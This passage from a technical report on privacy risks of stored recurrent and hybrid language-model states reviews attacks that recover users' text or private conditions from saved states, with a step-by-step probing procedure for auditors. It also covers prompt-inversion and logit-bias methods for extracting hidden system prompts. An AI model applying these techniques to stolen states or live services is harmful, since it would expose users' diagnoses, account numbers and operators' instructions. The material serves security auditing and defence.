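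- **Inputs to recurrent layers.** FrontierReplay and ReplaySSM temporarily store separate data for successive tokens, which could serve as targets in the same way.
- **States saved close together.** During speculative decoding, a server briefly holds a state for each drafted token, and a thief with all of them could check one token at a time. Checkpoints 528 tokens apart would leave 528 tokens to guess at once.

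An operator should therefore assume that anyone with the weights can recover the text of a complete saved session from a hybrid model. It is harder to say whether the text can be recovered from the recurrent state alone. This question arises for models without attention, such as RWKV-7, and for servers that can discard KV entries while keeping the recurrent state, such as SGLang.

### Training a decoder to write out the text

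A thief who cannot search for the text can train a second model to reconstruct it from the states. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find out what Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, forgets. The study used models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Hossain and colleagues ran a passage through an unmodified Mamba model and kept its recurrent and convolution states after the last token. They then loaded both into a second copy of the model, the decoder, and trained it to write out the original passage. The decoder received only the states, not the text. It was trained on 282 million tokens from the non-copyrighted parts of the Pile, the text collection that Mamba's developers had used. They trained separate decoders for passages of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens. For the largest model, training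 took several weeks on a single GPU, which a determined attacker could easily afford.

Hossain and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE F1, which measures the word overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 100. On 700 new passages, the decoder for the 130-million-parameter model scored 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better, especially on long passages. When they replaced the text with 256 random numbers, the small model's score dropped to 0.5.

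The part of the study most relevant to privacy used news articles with labels for names and parts of speech. Here, Hossain and colleagues compared how often each token occurred in the original and in the reconstruction:

| | Mamba-130M | Mamba-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the recurrent state | 589,824 numbers | 3,145,728 numbers |
| Numbers missing from 256-token passages | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Organisation names missing | 35.8% | 12.3% |

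In both models, numbers were lost more often than any other part of speech, and organisations more often than any other type of name. The measure ignores position, so a number counts as recovered even if it appears in the wrong sentence. When the decoder got a number wrong, it usually got most of the characters wrong, as when it wrote 57 for 42. Someone reading the reconstruction would see a plausible figure with no sign that it was false.

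The losses also varied with the kind of text. At 256 tokens, the small model scored 41.6 on mathematics and 69.7 on web pages. It scored 59.7 on tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 on versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. In general, the less likely the model found a passage, the more of it was lost. Hossain and colleagues link this to how often words appear in training data. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. They found an association but did not test whether rarity causes the loss.

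This pattern is the reverse of what Słowikowski and Majewski found in GPT-2, where digits and names were easiest to recover and "the" was hardest. The difference in methods probably explains much of the contrast. The GPT-2 search checks each token against its own stored vector, and a rare token stands out from its neighbours. Hossain and colleagues' decoder has to write a whole passage from a shared state, and it can fill gaps with words that usually go together, but it can't fill in a phone number this way. Some of the words it gets right may therefore be guesses that reveal little about what the state holds.

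The study does not settle whether the beginning of a passage is safer than the end. Hossain and colleagues write in their text that the decoder loses early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but in their caption for the same chart they report more errors at later positions. The conflict might arise because losing a token and writing it in the wrong place are different errors. Until someone resolves it, an operator cannot use this study to argue that the start of a session is lost first.

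### Why lack of space does not explain the loss

Mamba's state, like that of Qwen3.5-2B, has far more room than the text needs. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token takes about 15.6 bits, so a passage of 256 tokens needs at most about 4,000:

256 × 15.6 ≈ 4,000 bits

The state of Mamba-130M contains 24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers, or more than 140 for each bit of the passage. Even if each number could reliably store only one bit, the state would have ample room for the passage. The decoder recovered almost none of the random numbers in the text, although they need no more space than other tokens.

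Earlier work on forgetting focused on the limited size of the state. Hossain and colleagues cite *Repeat After Me*, a 2024 paper by Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which derived an upper limit on the length of text that Mamba can copy exactly. Such a limit must exist because a state of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ values, while a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴺ texts of N tokens. Each text needs its own state to be copied exactly, so N can be at most B / log₂V.

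At 16 bits per number, Mamba-130M's state has about 9.4 million bits, which puts this limit at roughly 600,000 tokens. The decoder was already losing a third of the overlap at 256 tokens, so the limit is far too high to explain that loss. It is also too high to protect a session of ordinary length.

Two other explanations are more likely and have different consequences for privacy. Mamba may discard details because its training rewards predicting the next token, which seldom requires an exact copy of an earlier number. In that case, a better attack would not recover them. Alternatively, the state may still contain details that the decoder failed to extract. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely to change their main findings, partly because they reproduced earlier results on forgetting. For a security assessment, their scores are best treated as a minimum,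 since a better decoder could recover more.

### Names, diagnoses and account numbers

Someone with the model's weights can recover names, diagnoses and account numbers from a stored KV cache or from separate vectors stored for each token, so the type of private detail makes little difference. The GPT-2 results suggest that rare words and digits may even be easier to recover than the words around them.

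With a recurrent state alone, the answer depends on the detail:

- **Names.** The larger Mamba model lost only about one organisation token in eight, and other types of name fared better. A reconstruction of a short passage would probably include most of the names in it, though it might attach some to the wrong facts.
- **Diagnoses.** Hossain and colleagues did not measure them separately. Their samples from medical papers scored about as well as most other kinds of text, so medical language as such seems to offer no protection. An unusual drug name could be harder to recover than a common illness.
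- **Account numbers.** An account number often takes several tokens, and one wrong token makes it useless. If each token had the 77.3% chance of surviving that numbers had in the larger model, and the losses were independent, all four tokens of a number would survive about 36% of the time. In the small model, the figure would be about 6%. Real account numbers may do worse, because news articles contain many short and common numbers.

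An attacker might also correct errors in a reconstruction by using the final state to check a complete text, though not one token at a time. If a decoder recovered the lithium message with only the dose wrong, the attacker could run the text through the model with each plausible dose and see which version reproduced the stolen state. Errors elsewhere in the session would make this harder, and a long account number would require many more attempts. Hossain and colleagues did not test this method.

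An attacker who cannot reconstruct a passage may still learn private facts it contained, such as whether someone has bipolar disorder. Fu and colleagues identified people's private conditions with accuracy well above chance from a random 0.149% of a Granite model's recurrent state, without reconstructing any sentences.

The results for Mamba leave much untested. The longest passages had 256 tokens, while a real session can have thousands. The models were small, used no attention and had a simpler update rule than Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention. Qwen3.5-2B's state is eight times the size of Mamba-130M's, and larger models did better in most of Hossain and colleagues' tests, but that is weak evidence about a different design. They also built their decoder to study memory. An attacker could instead train one on medical chats, reward it for getting names and numbers right, and check its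 output against the stolen state.

Session length is less of an obstacle for the earliest checkpoint that includes the private message. If the service adds only short instructions, the checkpoint that SGLang saves after the woman's first request may summarise just a few hundred tokens. The decoder still recovered most of the words at lengths close to that, so an auditor with time to attack only one checkpoint should choose this one.

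## Testing whether particular private facts can be read from a state

An attacker who only wants to know whether the woman has bipolar disorder doesn't need to reconstruct the text. They can train a probe to choose among a few possible conditions. Picking one of four equally likely answers takes two bits of information, while a 256-token passage can take about 4,000. Training a probe also takes far less compute than training a decoder. An ordinary computer can train a simple probe in seconds, so an auditor can start with this test.

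### How to run the test

The steps below adapt the procedure of Fu and colleagues for an auditor who wants to know whether stored states reveal which of four conditions a user mentioned:

1. Write sessions for several hundred invented people. Make the four conditions equally common and unrelated to anything else in the sessions.
2. Run the sessions through the model and save each recurrent state at the same point, before any question about the condition.
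3. Pick a few thousand positions in the state at random, and read the numbers at those same positions, called coordinates, from every state.
4. Keep some people and some wordings out of training, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising a person or a phrase.
5. Train a simple classifier on the remaining people.
6. Test it on the people kept out, and compare its score with a baseline that has seen only the training labels. With four equally common conditions, the baseline scores 25%. For age, it gives everyone the median age of the training group.

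The first step guards against the common error of mistaking a correlated feature for the private fact. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed that a probe can seem to detect an absent concept if another feature tends to occur with it. If the invented people with diabetes asked for recipes more often than the others, a probe could score well by detecting the recipe requests.

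Fu and colleagues used a ridge classifier, which computes a score for each condition c from the coordinates xⱼ:

score(c) = b(c) + Σⱼ wⱼ(c) · (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Here mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and spread of coordinate j across the people in the training set, and the classifier picks the condition with the highest score. Training chooses the weights w that minimize the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

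With 8,192 coordinates and only 384 people in the training set, such a classifier could fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so its accuracy on those people is uninformative. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes studies that retrained probes on random labels to see how much the probes could memorise. An auditor can likewise retrain the probe on shuffled conditions. If it still beats the baseline on new people, the test is flawed.

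### Facts stated in the session

Fu and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, with 384 invented people for training and 128 for testing in each of two runs. Every session stated a private condition and a "vault word", a secret unrelated to the condition. It also gave the model three rules for answering the commands PING, STATUS and VERIFY. Each fact or rule had four possible values.

The probes used 8,192 coordinates, or 0.174% of the state. Fu and colleagues rounded each coordinate to eight bits and kept only the count of ones among those bits, from 0 to 8. At four bits per count, the sample from one person would fit into 4 kB.

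| What the probe predicted | Chance | Correct in the first and second run |
|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 25% | 83.6% and 89.1% |
| Vault word | 25% | 43.0% and 33.6% |
| Condition and vault word together | 6.25% | 36.7% and 29.7% |
| Rule for PING | 25% | 50.0% and 47.7% |
| Rule for STATUS | 25% | 43.0% and 43.8% |
| Rule for VERIFY | 25% | 35.2% and 40.6% |

The condition was much easier to read than the vault word, although both had four options. This may be because a condition's meaning influences how the model processes the rest of the session, whereas a vault word is arbitrary, but the experiment did not test this. The second run's 33.6% is weak evidence by itself, since guessing would do at least as well about one time in 50. Still, the state probably holds more about the vault word than these scores suggest, because in a separate test Fu and colleagues recovered it for 42 of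 64 people from the power use of a chip reading selected columns of the state.

A thief who copied one sample, a few kilobytes in size, could also decide later which facts to look for in it. In a third set of sessions, Fu and colleagues fixed the coordinates using only the condition, the vault word and the PING rule. They then trained new probes for the other two rules. These probes were right for 47 and 45 of 128 people, against 32 expected by chance.

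The team repeated the test on Granite-4.0-H-350M, training the probes on 96 people and testing them on 64 sessions from 32 others. The probes identified the condition from random samples of 8,192 coordinates in 68.8% of sessions in one run and 82.8% in the other. Each run used new people and coordinates, and a gap of this size is not surprising with so few people. The probes identified a response rule in every session.

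Fu and colleagues then added random noise to the Granite samples:

| Noise (standard deviation, on the 0-to-8 scale) | Condition | Response rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% and 82.8% | 100% in both runs |
| 1 | 49.4% to 55.2% | 88.6% to 90.9% |
| 2 | 36.9% to 41.7% | 68.8% to 71.1% |

The noise lowered the scores, but not as far as 25%. The probes had been trained on clean samples, and an attacker who knew about the noise could train on noisy ones instead.

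An attacker who can study complete training states needs far fewer coordinates. Fu and colleagues ranked Granite's coordinates by how strongly they differed between conditions among the people in the training set. Using the best 32, they correctly identified the condition in 75.0% of test sessions in both runs, and the 32 counts would fit into 16 bytes. In the first run, these coordinates were spread over 14 layers, so protecting only a few layers might leave the condition readable. Most of the best coordinates for the response rule were in the last two recurrent layers.

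### Traits the writer never stated

A state can also reveal things that a user has not said outright. Fu and colleagues tested this on SynthPAI, a collection of 7,823 comments by 300 invented authors. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) made the collection by giving language-model agents detailed profiles and having them chat in simulated Reddit threads (*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*). They told the agents to write in character without explicitly revealing their personal attributes.

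Fu and colleagues ran the comments through Qwen3.5-2B without the profile labels and read 8,192 coordinates, this time as raw numbers. They divided the authors into five groups of 60 and predicted the ages in each group with a probe trained on the other four. The estimates were wrong by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 for the baseline. They fell within five years of the true age for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the baseline. The probe was more accurate than the baseline for 216 authors and less accurate for 84.

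The team also tested eight traits with fixed categories. After correcting for the number of traits tested, it reports predicting sex, relationship status and education better than always choosing the most common answer would. Removing explicit statements of age or sex from prompts would therefore not necessarily keep those facts out of the states a service stores.

### After the conversation moves on

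In their 24-turn test on Qwen3.5-2B, Fu and colleagues also applied the probe after 4 and 12 public turns, without retraining it. Its accuracy for the condition dropped after the first public turns but did not decline steadily from there to 42.2% at the end of the test. By then the sessions were about 947 tokens long, and they could still predict the response rule for 45.3% of people.

Each of these sessions had a matched control with the same public conversation, user name and number of tokens. The control differed only in giving the user a different private condition and omitting the original response rules. When Fu and colleagues scored the probe's answers on the controls against the original person's condition, 21.1% matched. A probe that relied on the topic of the public turns, the user's name or the length of the session would have scored equally well on both versions, so the difference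 must come from the private opening.

The control score may understate how often guessing would be right. If the substitute was one of the other three conditions, a working probe would sometimes detect it, and Fu and colleagues would count that answer as wrong. This would push the control below 25%, so the advantage over guessing is better put at 17 percentage points than at 21.

The control also does not show that the recurrent layers preserved the condition on their own. The model's attention layers could look up the opening message throughout the session and pass information from it to the recurrent layers. A model without attention might lose the condition sooner.

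Probe accuracy can also drop over time in attention models. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran a similar test on three of them in *Reading Between the Prompts*. A simulated user stated an age group, gender, race or economic status and then talked about neutral subjects for six rounds. Probes trained on the introductions stayed above 90% accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B but fell to 67% for age on OLMo 2 7B. Part of such a drop may occur because later text shifts the numbers the probe reads away from those it was trained on. An attacker could avoid this by training the probe on states from sessions of the same length as the one that produced the stolen state, so 42.2% is not necessarily an upper limit.

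### Which limits an attacker could remove

An attacker can easily get labelled sessions for an open model by writing as many as needed, stating a known condition in each, and running them on a downloaded copy. For a closed model, the attacker would also need a way to read the states of their own sessions, which limits the attack mainly to insiders.

A probe chooses from a short list of answers, but an attacker can lengthen the list or train a separate probe for each question. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) trained probes on the recurrent states of two Mamba-2 models to identify which of 20 professions belonged to a given name in a long list. The profession was easier to read, and could be read from earlier layers, when the word "target" came before the entry. A phrase such as "my diagnosis is" might have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this.

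No list can cover every possible account number or sentence. *Activation Oracles* (2025) may offer a way around this by training language models to answer open questions about another model's activations. The method works on attention models but has not been shown to work on recurrent states.

Fu and colleagues used only synthetic private histories, and their test sessions followed the same general plan as the training sessions. Real users vary much more. The best available comparison is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which trained probes on synthetic chats with an attention model. The probes scored 94% to 98% on further synthetic chats. When 19 real people used the system, average accuracy for age, gender and education reached 78% after six turns. This shows that probes trained on synthetic users can work on real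 ones, though the figure may not hold for other groups because most of the participants were young and highly educated.

Some of the loss may come from differences in style. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined Chen and colleagues' synthetic chats and found that a classifier using only counts of words and letter sequences predicted the traits with 92% to 98% accuracy. When Garg trained it on chats from one language model and tested it on chats from another, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. The classifier had partly learned how one model writes when imitating a teenager or a graduate. A probe trained on SynthPAI could have the same weakness.

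The probe was tested on equal numbers of each condition, but a real service's users may not be evenly split among them. Suppose that 2% of users have bipolar disorder and the rest have one of the other three conditions. If the probe is right 83.6% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it will flag about 70 of every 1,000 users as bipolar, and only about 17 of those will have the disorder. An attacker could flag only the users with the highest scores, but would then miss more real cases.

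For rare facts, overall accuracy can therefore overstate or understate leakage. In this example, a baseline that never answered "bipolar" would be right for 98% of users and reveal nothing about any of them. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found that always guessing the most common value beat three published attacks on other kinds of model in three of four settings. An auditor should report how many flagged users have the condition and how many users with the condition the probe misses.

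**Small models and short sessions.** Yarden and colleagues probed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so state probes are not limited to very small models. Nobody has published such tests on the largest hybrids, such as Kimi K3, or on sessions of tens of thousands of tokens. In Hossain and colleagues' reconstructions, larger Mamba models generally kept more of the text, so operators have no reason to assume that a larger model is safer. Longer sessions may weaken the signal, but 24 turns is too few to tell by how much.

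These attacks require some, but not all, of the numbers in the state itself, so a partial memory dump or an interrupted transfer could be enough.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may fail to find information that the state contains. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained a probe to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones using the final recurrent state of Mamba-130M. After ten rounds of training, the probe labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, although 322 were not. The states of different sentences pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and Wagh and Singh concluded that the probe had received practically the same input every time.

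The state did hold some information about the text, since the same kind of probe on the same kind of state classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Hossain and colleagues' decoder also recovered most of the words in 128-token passages from the states of the same model. Wagh and Singh had averaged each group of 16 numbers in the state into one, which discards much of the detail. They also rescaled each state separately, which leaves in place whatever all the states have in common. Fu and colleagues' classifier instead subtracts the average of each coordinate across people, so small differences between states stand out. Wagh and Singh's averaging and rescaling may explain why their probe failed the grammar test, though nobody has rerun the test to check.

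*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes what a probe can show about a state. Let p(s) be the probe's output for a state s. If p(s₁) and p(s₂) differ, the two states must differ, but equal outputs don't prove that the states are the same, because the probe may have discarded the difference. A probe that reads 0.174% of a state cannot detect anything stored only in the rest.

More training on the system under test does not always help an oracle read it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of an attention model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model that was hiding the same word named it only 35% of the time, even though a linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's activations. An auditor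 should therefore try more than one kind of reader before accepting a negative result.

The number of people tested also affects whether a small leak can be detected. With 128 people and four answer options, a probe must get at least 41 answers right, or 32%, to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level. A probe with a true accuracy of 30% would do so only about a third of the time. With 1,000 people, the threshold falls to 27.3%, and the same probe would reach it about 97% of the time.

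Two further checks help to interpret a low score:

- **Plant a fact that should be easy to find.** The auditor can state a condition just before saving the state and run the same probe. If it fails here too, the earlier failure reveals little about what the state had lost.
- **Find out how much the text itself gives away.** When GPT-4 read the SynthPAI comments directly, Yukhymenko and colleagues counted its estimate of age as correct for only 69.4% of the cases. No probe on a state can recover what the text never contained. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but it still recovered about the same share of what the data made it possible to infer.

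If the probe passes the first check and still finds nothing, the auditor can read the whole state instead of a sample, test each layer separately, add training sessions and try a more flexible classifier. A report of a negative result should give the model, the point at which the states were saved, the probes tried, the number of people tested and the smallest effect the test could have detected. Even a thorough negative result covers only the questions the auditor asked. For example, a probe for bipolar disorder does not test whether the state reveals that someone takes lithium.

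## What later replies reveal about earlier context

Someone who sees only a model's output, and so cannot run a probe, could still learn about the lithium message in three ways. They could ask about it, and the model could repeat it. If the service shows the model's probabilities, they might see that "lithium" is unusually likely after "I take". The message could also influence ordinary replies. If someone later asks for a low-salt recipe, the model might warn that cutting down on salt can raise lithium levels, or pick a saltier dish without explaining why.

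In a hybrid model, a reply that reveals earlier context could draw on the KV cache or the recurrent state. Recent experiments separate the two and find that they affect replies differently.

### Answering from one memory at a time

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3.5-4B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs attention and Mamba side by side. Their method, which they call split-prefill, splits each prompt into a context and a question. The model processed the context as usual, then answered the question with only the KV cache, only the recurrent and convolution states, or both.

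In two of the four tasks, the model had to return an exact item, either the value stored under a key in a small dictionary or the word at a given position in a list. The other two tested the manner of the reply. Their context included an instruction to answer only in a certain language or to play a character such as a pirate, and the question did not mention that instruction.

| Correct answers | Qwen: both | Qwen: KV cache only | Qwen: state only | Falcon: both | Falcon: KV cache only | Falcon: state only |
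|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a key | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Word at a position | 100% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Requested language | 97% | 1% | 70% | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Requested character | 69% | 14% | 49% | 71% | 6% | 28% |

With only the recurrent state, neither model found the right item in any of 600 attempts at each retrieval task. Shortening the dictionaries and lists made no difference, so a shortage of space does not explain the failure. Retrieval also fell to zero in Kimi-Linear-48B, a much larger hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention. The results for manner varied more. In two larger versions of Falcon-H1, the character came through better from the KV cache than from the state (29% versus 25% with 7 billion parameters, and 33% versus 18% with 34 billion).

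In normal use, the model never runs with one memory emptied, so the emptying itself could cause some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also ran a state-swap test, in which both memories are full. They processed two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction, and combined the first context's KV cache with the second's recurrent state. If the first context stored the requested value and the second asked for German, the model gave the first context's value in German. Both the value and the language followed this pattern in every trial with Qwen3.5-4B and in 99% of trials with Falcon-H1-3B.

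A model can also follow an instruction it cannot quote. When asked which language it should use, Qwen3.5-9B with only the KV cache gave the language's English name 90% of the time and the name in that language 5% of the time. With only the recurrent state, the figures were 10% and 95%. A service's hidden instruction to treat a user as vulnerable might likewise show in the tone of the replies, though nobody has tested this.

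An auditor who repeats these tests can miss a leak because of a software fault. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when they process one token at a time. If the auditor enters the whole question at once, the software starts from an empty state and gives no error message. On one model, Afendulev and colleagues found that restoring the state changed none of the output scores until they entered the question token by token. Auditors should therefore first check that restoring the state changes the scores.

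### Recognising words that were never there

A model that cannot reproduce a word from its recurrent state may still react to the word's meaning. Afendulev and colleagues adapted a memory test from psychology. They gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether the exact word "sleep" had appeared.

With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered yes for 98% of the words in the list, but it also wrongly answered yes for 87% of related words that were not in the list and 10% of unrelated ones. With only the KV cache, it answered yes for 71% of the listed words and none of the absent ones. With only its recurrent state, Falcon-H1-3B answered yes for 72% of the listed words, 45% of the related words and almost none of the unrelated ones.

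In a second test, Qwen was given lists containing words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", then asked whether "sunlight" had appeared. Using its state alone, it accepted 32% of these recombined words, compared with 18% when only the first part had appeared in the list and 5% when only the second had. The state seems to keep parts and meanings better than the exact words they came from.

Suppose an attacker loads a stolen recurrent state into the model and asks whether the session contained the word "lithium". If the session was equally likely to contain the word or to be about something unrelated, a yes would raise the probability that it contained the word from 50% to 91%, based on Qwen's rates for the word lists. If the alternative was instead a session full of related words, a yes would raise the probability only to 53%. The attacker would learn the subject, which may be the most sensitive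 part, but could wrongly conclude that someone who had asked about a different psychiatric drug was taking lithium.

### Replacing the state before the question

In normal use, a hybrid has both a recurrent state and a KV cache, so the state might not affect a reply when the cache already supplies the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by moving states between sessions on Qwen3.5-2B.

The experiment used 32 invented people and compared sessions that differed only in the rule for answering the command VERIFY. The four rules each required a different answer, which gave 12 ordered pairs of sessions per person and 384 in total. In each pair, the researchers stopped the first session before the user's next turn, replaced its recurrent state with the second session's, and left its KV cache unchanged. The model processed the question only after this swap.

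They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each pair, they subtracted the logit of the first session's answer from that of the second session's answer. Replacing the state raised this difference in all 384 pairs, by 1.811 on average. Each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the second session's answer became about six times as likely relative to the first's.

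The average shift was 2.275 with no intervening public turns. After 24 public turns it was 1.587, which still multiplies the odds by almost five. Copying a state from the same session had no effect. The last six recurrent layers accounted for nearly all of the shift, and also replacing the convolution state had no measurable further effect.

This shows that the recurrent state influences later output even when the KV cache is intact, though a user might not notice. If the first session's answer started out 100 times as likely as the second's, it would still be about 16 times as likely after the change, and the model would almost always give the same reply. The sessions also differed in a response rule rather than a medical condition, so the result agrees with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that the state affects how a model responds, but it doesn't show that a diagnosis would alter replies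 about recipes.

In a smaller test on Granite-4.0-H-350M, the shift was 7.47 logits. Fu and colleagues replaced the state in this test after the model had processed the question, so the state may already have contained part of the answer.

### What a state contains and what the model uses

These results seem to conflict with those from Fu and colleagues' probe, which identified the private condition for more than 80% of people from the state of Qwen3.5-2B. Yet the larger Qwen3.5-4B could not return a single dictionary value from its state.

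This is partly because the probe had an easier task. It chose among four conditions, while the model had to produce one exact, arbitrary word. The probe also did much worse on the arbitrary vault word than on the condition, and the false-recognition tests suggest that the state retains meaning best.

The probe and the model also read the state differently. A recurrent layer multiplies its state by a query computed with the model's fixed weights, and later layers turn the result into a word. A probe can combine any of the numbers it receives, using weights trained to answer one question. If a diagnosis raised a number in one layer and lowered another in a distant layer, a probe could learn to subtract one from the other, but the model would make that comparison only if its own training had taught it to.

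A state contains a fact if some reader can predict the fact from it, and the model uses the fact if changing the part of the state that holds it changes the output. Afendulev and colleagues make claims only about use and leave probing to later work. An operator worried about stolen states needs to know what they contain. A model's failure to answer is no evidence that a state is safe to share, because the state may contain facts the model doesn't use. Use matters more when an observer sees only the model's replies.

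The roles of recurrent and attention memory can overlap, even in hybrids. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that need two steps. The model reads that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and then has to say where the ball is. In hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward and attention layers were mainly responsible for finding "garden". But in four of seven hybrids, writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer moved the answer towards that fact.

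The change multiplied the odds of the new answer by 1.3 to 2.7, which would raise a 10% chance to between 13% and 23%. Kale and colleagues could not predict from a model's architecture or training whether it would show the effect. Their method may detect weak retrieval that split-prefill misses, because it replaces a memory with another the model produced and leaves attention working.

### Models without attention

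Purely recurrent models such as Mamba have no KV cache, so anything they recall from earlier text must come through their recurrent layers. They can recall exact items, though less reliably than attention models.

Yarden and colleagues gave two Mamba-2 models a name, followed by a long phone book, and asked for that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on long phone books. When the researchers instead strengthened the gates that control writing only for the right number's digits, accuracy came close to 100%. The models could therefore read a full phone number from their state if they had written it strongly enough. The added word also made the state easier for probes to read, so the information in the state increased along with the model's ability to use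 it.

Small Mamba models trained to remember pairs of items can learn a code for storing them in the recurrent state. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports that this state looked unreadable, but projecting it onto the vocabulary recovered a close approximation of the original table of pairs.

The contrast with hybrids probably comes from training. A hybrid can use attention for exact lookups, so it gains little from learning to do them with its recurrent layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites earlier work that traced retrieval to a mechanism called Gather-and-Aggregate and found that, in hybrids, the attention layers do the aggregation. Afendulev and colleagues did not train matched models with and without attention, so this explanation is untested.

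Even in a purely recurrent model, the state can contain more than the current output shows. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) looked for intermediate results in four Mamba models by reading either the recurrent state or the vectors passed between layers. In every model, the best readings of the state did better than readings of the vectors on at least four of six kinds of task.

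An operator of Mamba or RWKV-7 should therefore not rely on the zero scores from hybrids. Anyone who can continue a session on such a model may be able to get a private fact by asking for it.

### Reconstructing a hidden prompt from the output

An observer who cannot ask the model directly can try to reconstruct the prompt from the model's output. The most successful methods use probabilities as well as text.

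Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, introduced a method called PILS. It collects the logarithms of the model's token probabilities over many output steps and trains a second model to turn them into the prompt. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector h by a fixed matrix W. For any two tokens i and j, with rows wᵢ and wⱼ in that matrix:

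log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each such difference gives one linear equation about h, so the attacker needs only about as many probabilities as h has numbers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the attacker needs roughly 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277.

Few services show thousands of token probabilities, but an attacker can sometimes measure them through logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower a token's score. The attacker raises one token's score until the model outputs it, and the increase needed reveals the token's original probability. Removing this setting blocks the attack.

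Much of the leakage comes from the model echoing its prompt. For example, the word "fear" in one reply helped reveal "afraid" in the prompt. Asking the model for its prompt can also work. The best of several such requests recovered 64.5% of one set of prompts word for word from the base version of Llama 2, an older Meta model. It recovered none from the chat version, which developers had trained to follow instructions and avoid such repetition.

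Other methods need the model's weights. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes Inv²A, which converts replies into vectors and feeds them back into the same model to produce the prompt. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduces SODA, which searches for an input that reproduces the observed output.

| Study | What the attacker has | Model | Whole prompts recovered exactly |
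|---|---|---|---|
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for 64 output tokens | Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.1% of general instructions, 60.5% of coding requests, 13.0% of assistant chats |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for 32 output tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6%, 21.6% and 5.1% of the same three kinds |
| Ye and colleagues | Reply text and weights | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.43% of user prompts, 0.40% of system prompts |
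| Skapars and colleagues | All logits for one output token, and weights | TinyStories-33M | 79.5% of random inputs of 1 to 10 tokens |
| Skapars and colleagues | 25 tokens of output text, and weights | TinyStories-33M | 3.6% of the same inputs |

System prompts, the hidden instructions that a service adds, are longer and harder to recover word for word, but their meaning is easier to recover than their exact wording. A GPT-4o judge gave Ye and colleagues' reconstructions of system prompts a score of 94.2 out of 100, although only about two in 500 were exact. Some details leave no trace in a reply. Ye and colleagues point out that "3-1" and "1+1" both produce the answer "2".

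Skapars and colleagues ran SODA on 5,000 synthetic prompts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal data. It recovered 139 private tokens, less than 1% of the total, and no complete prompt. Nine of the recovered tokens came from passwords and 15 from identity card numbers.

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write backwards from a reply to its prompt, without using the target model's weights or probabilities. They trained it on text generated by the target model and 400 real prompts. On 100 test prompts, it reached a token F1 score of 63.6 for Qwen3-0.6B, but only 12 for Llama 2 7B Chat. They also report an "exact match" score of 64.8 for the Qwen model. This cannot be the share of prompts recovered in full, because each of those prompts would score 100 on F1, and the average F1 would then be at least 64.8.

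All the open models in these tests use attention without recurrent layers. The equation behind PILS covers only the final step from h to the logits. Hybrid models also have this step, so an attacker could try PILS on them. Its success would depend on how much the hidden text influences h, and none of these studies measured that for a recurrent or hybrid model. The prompts in these studies also came directly before the output, whereas the lithium message came about twenty questions earlier.

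### What an ordinary user can find out

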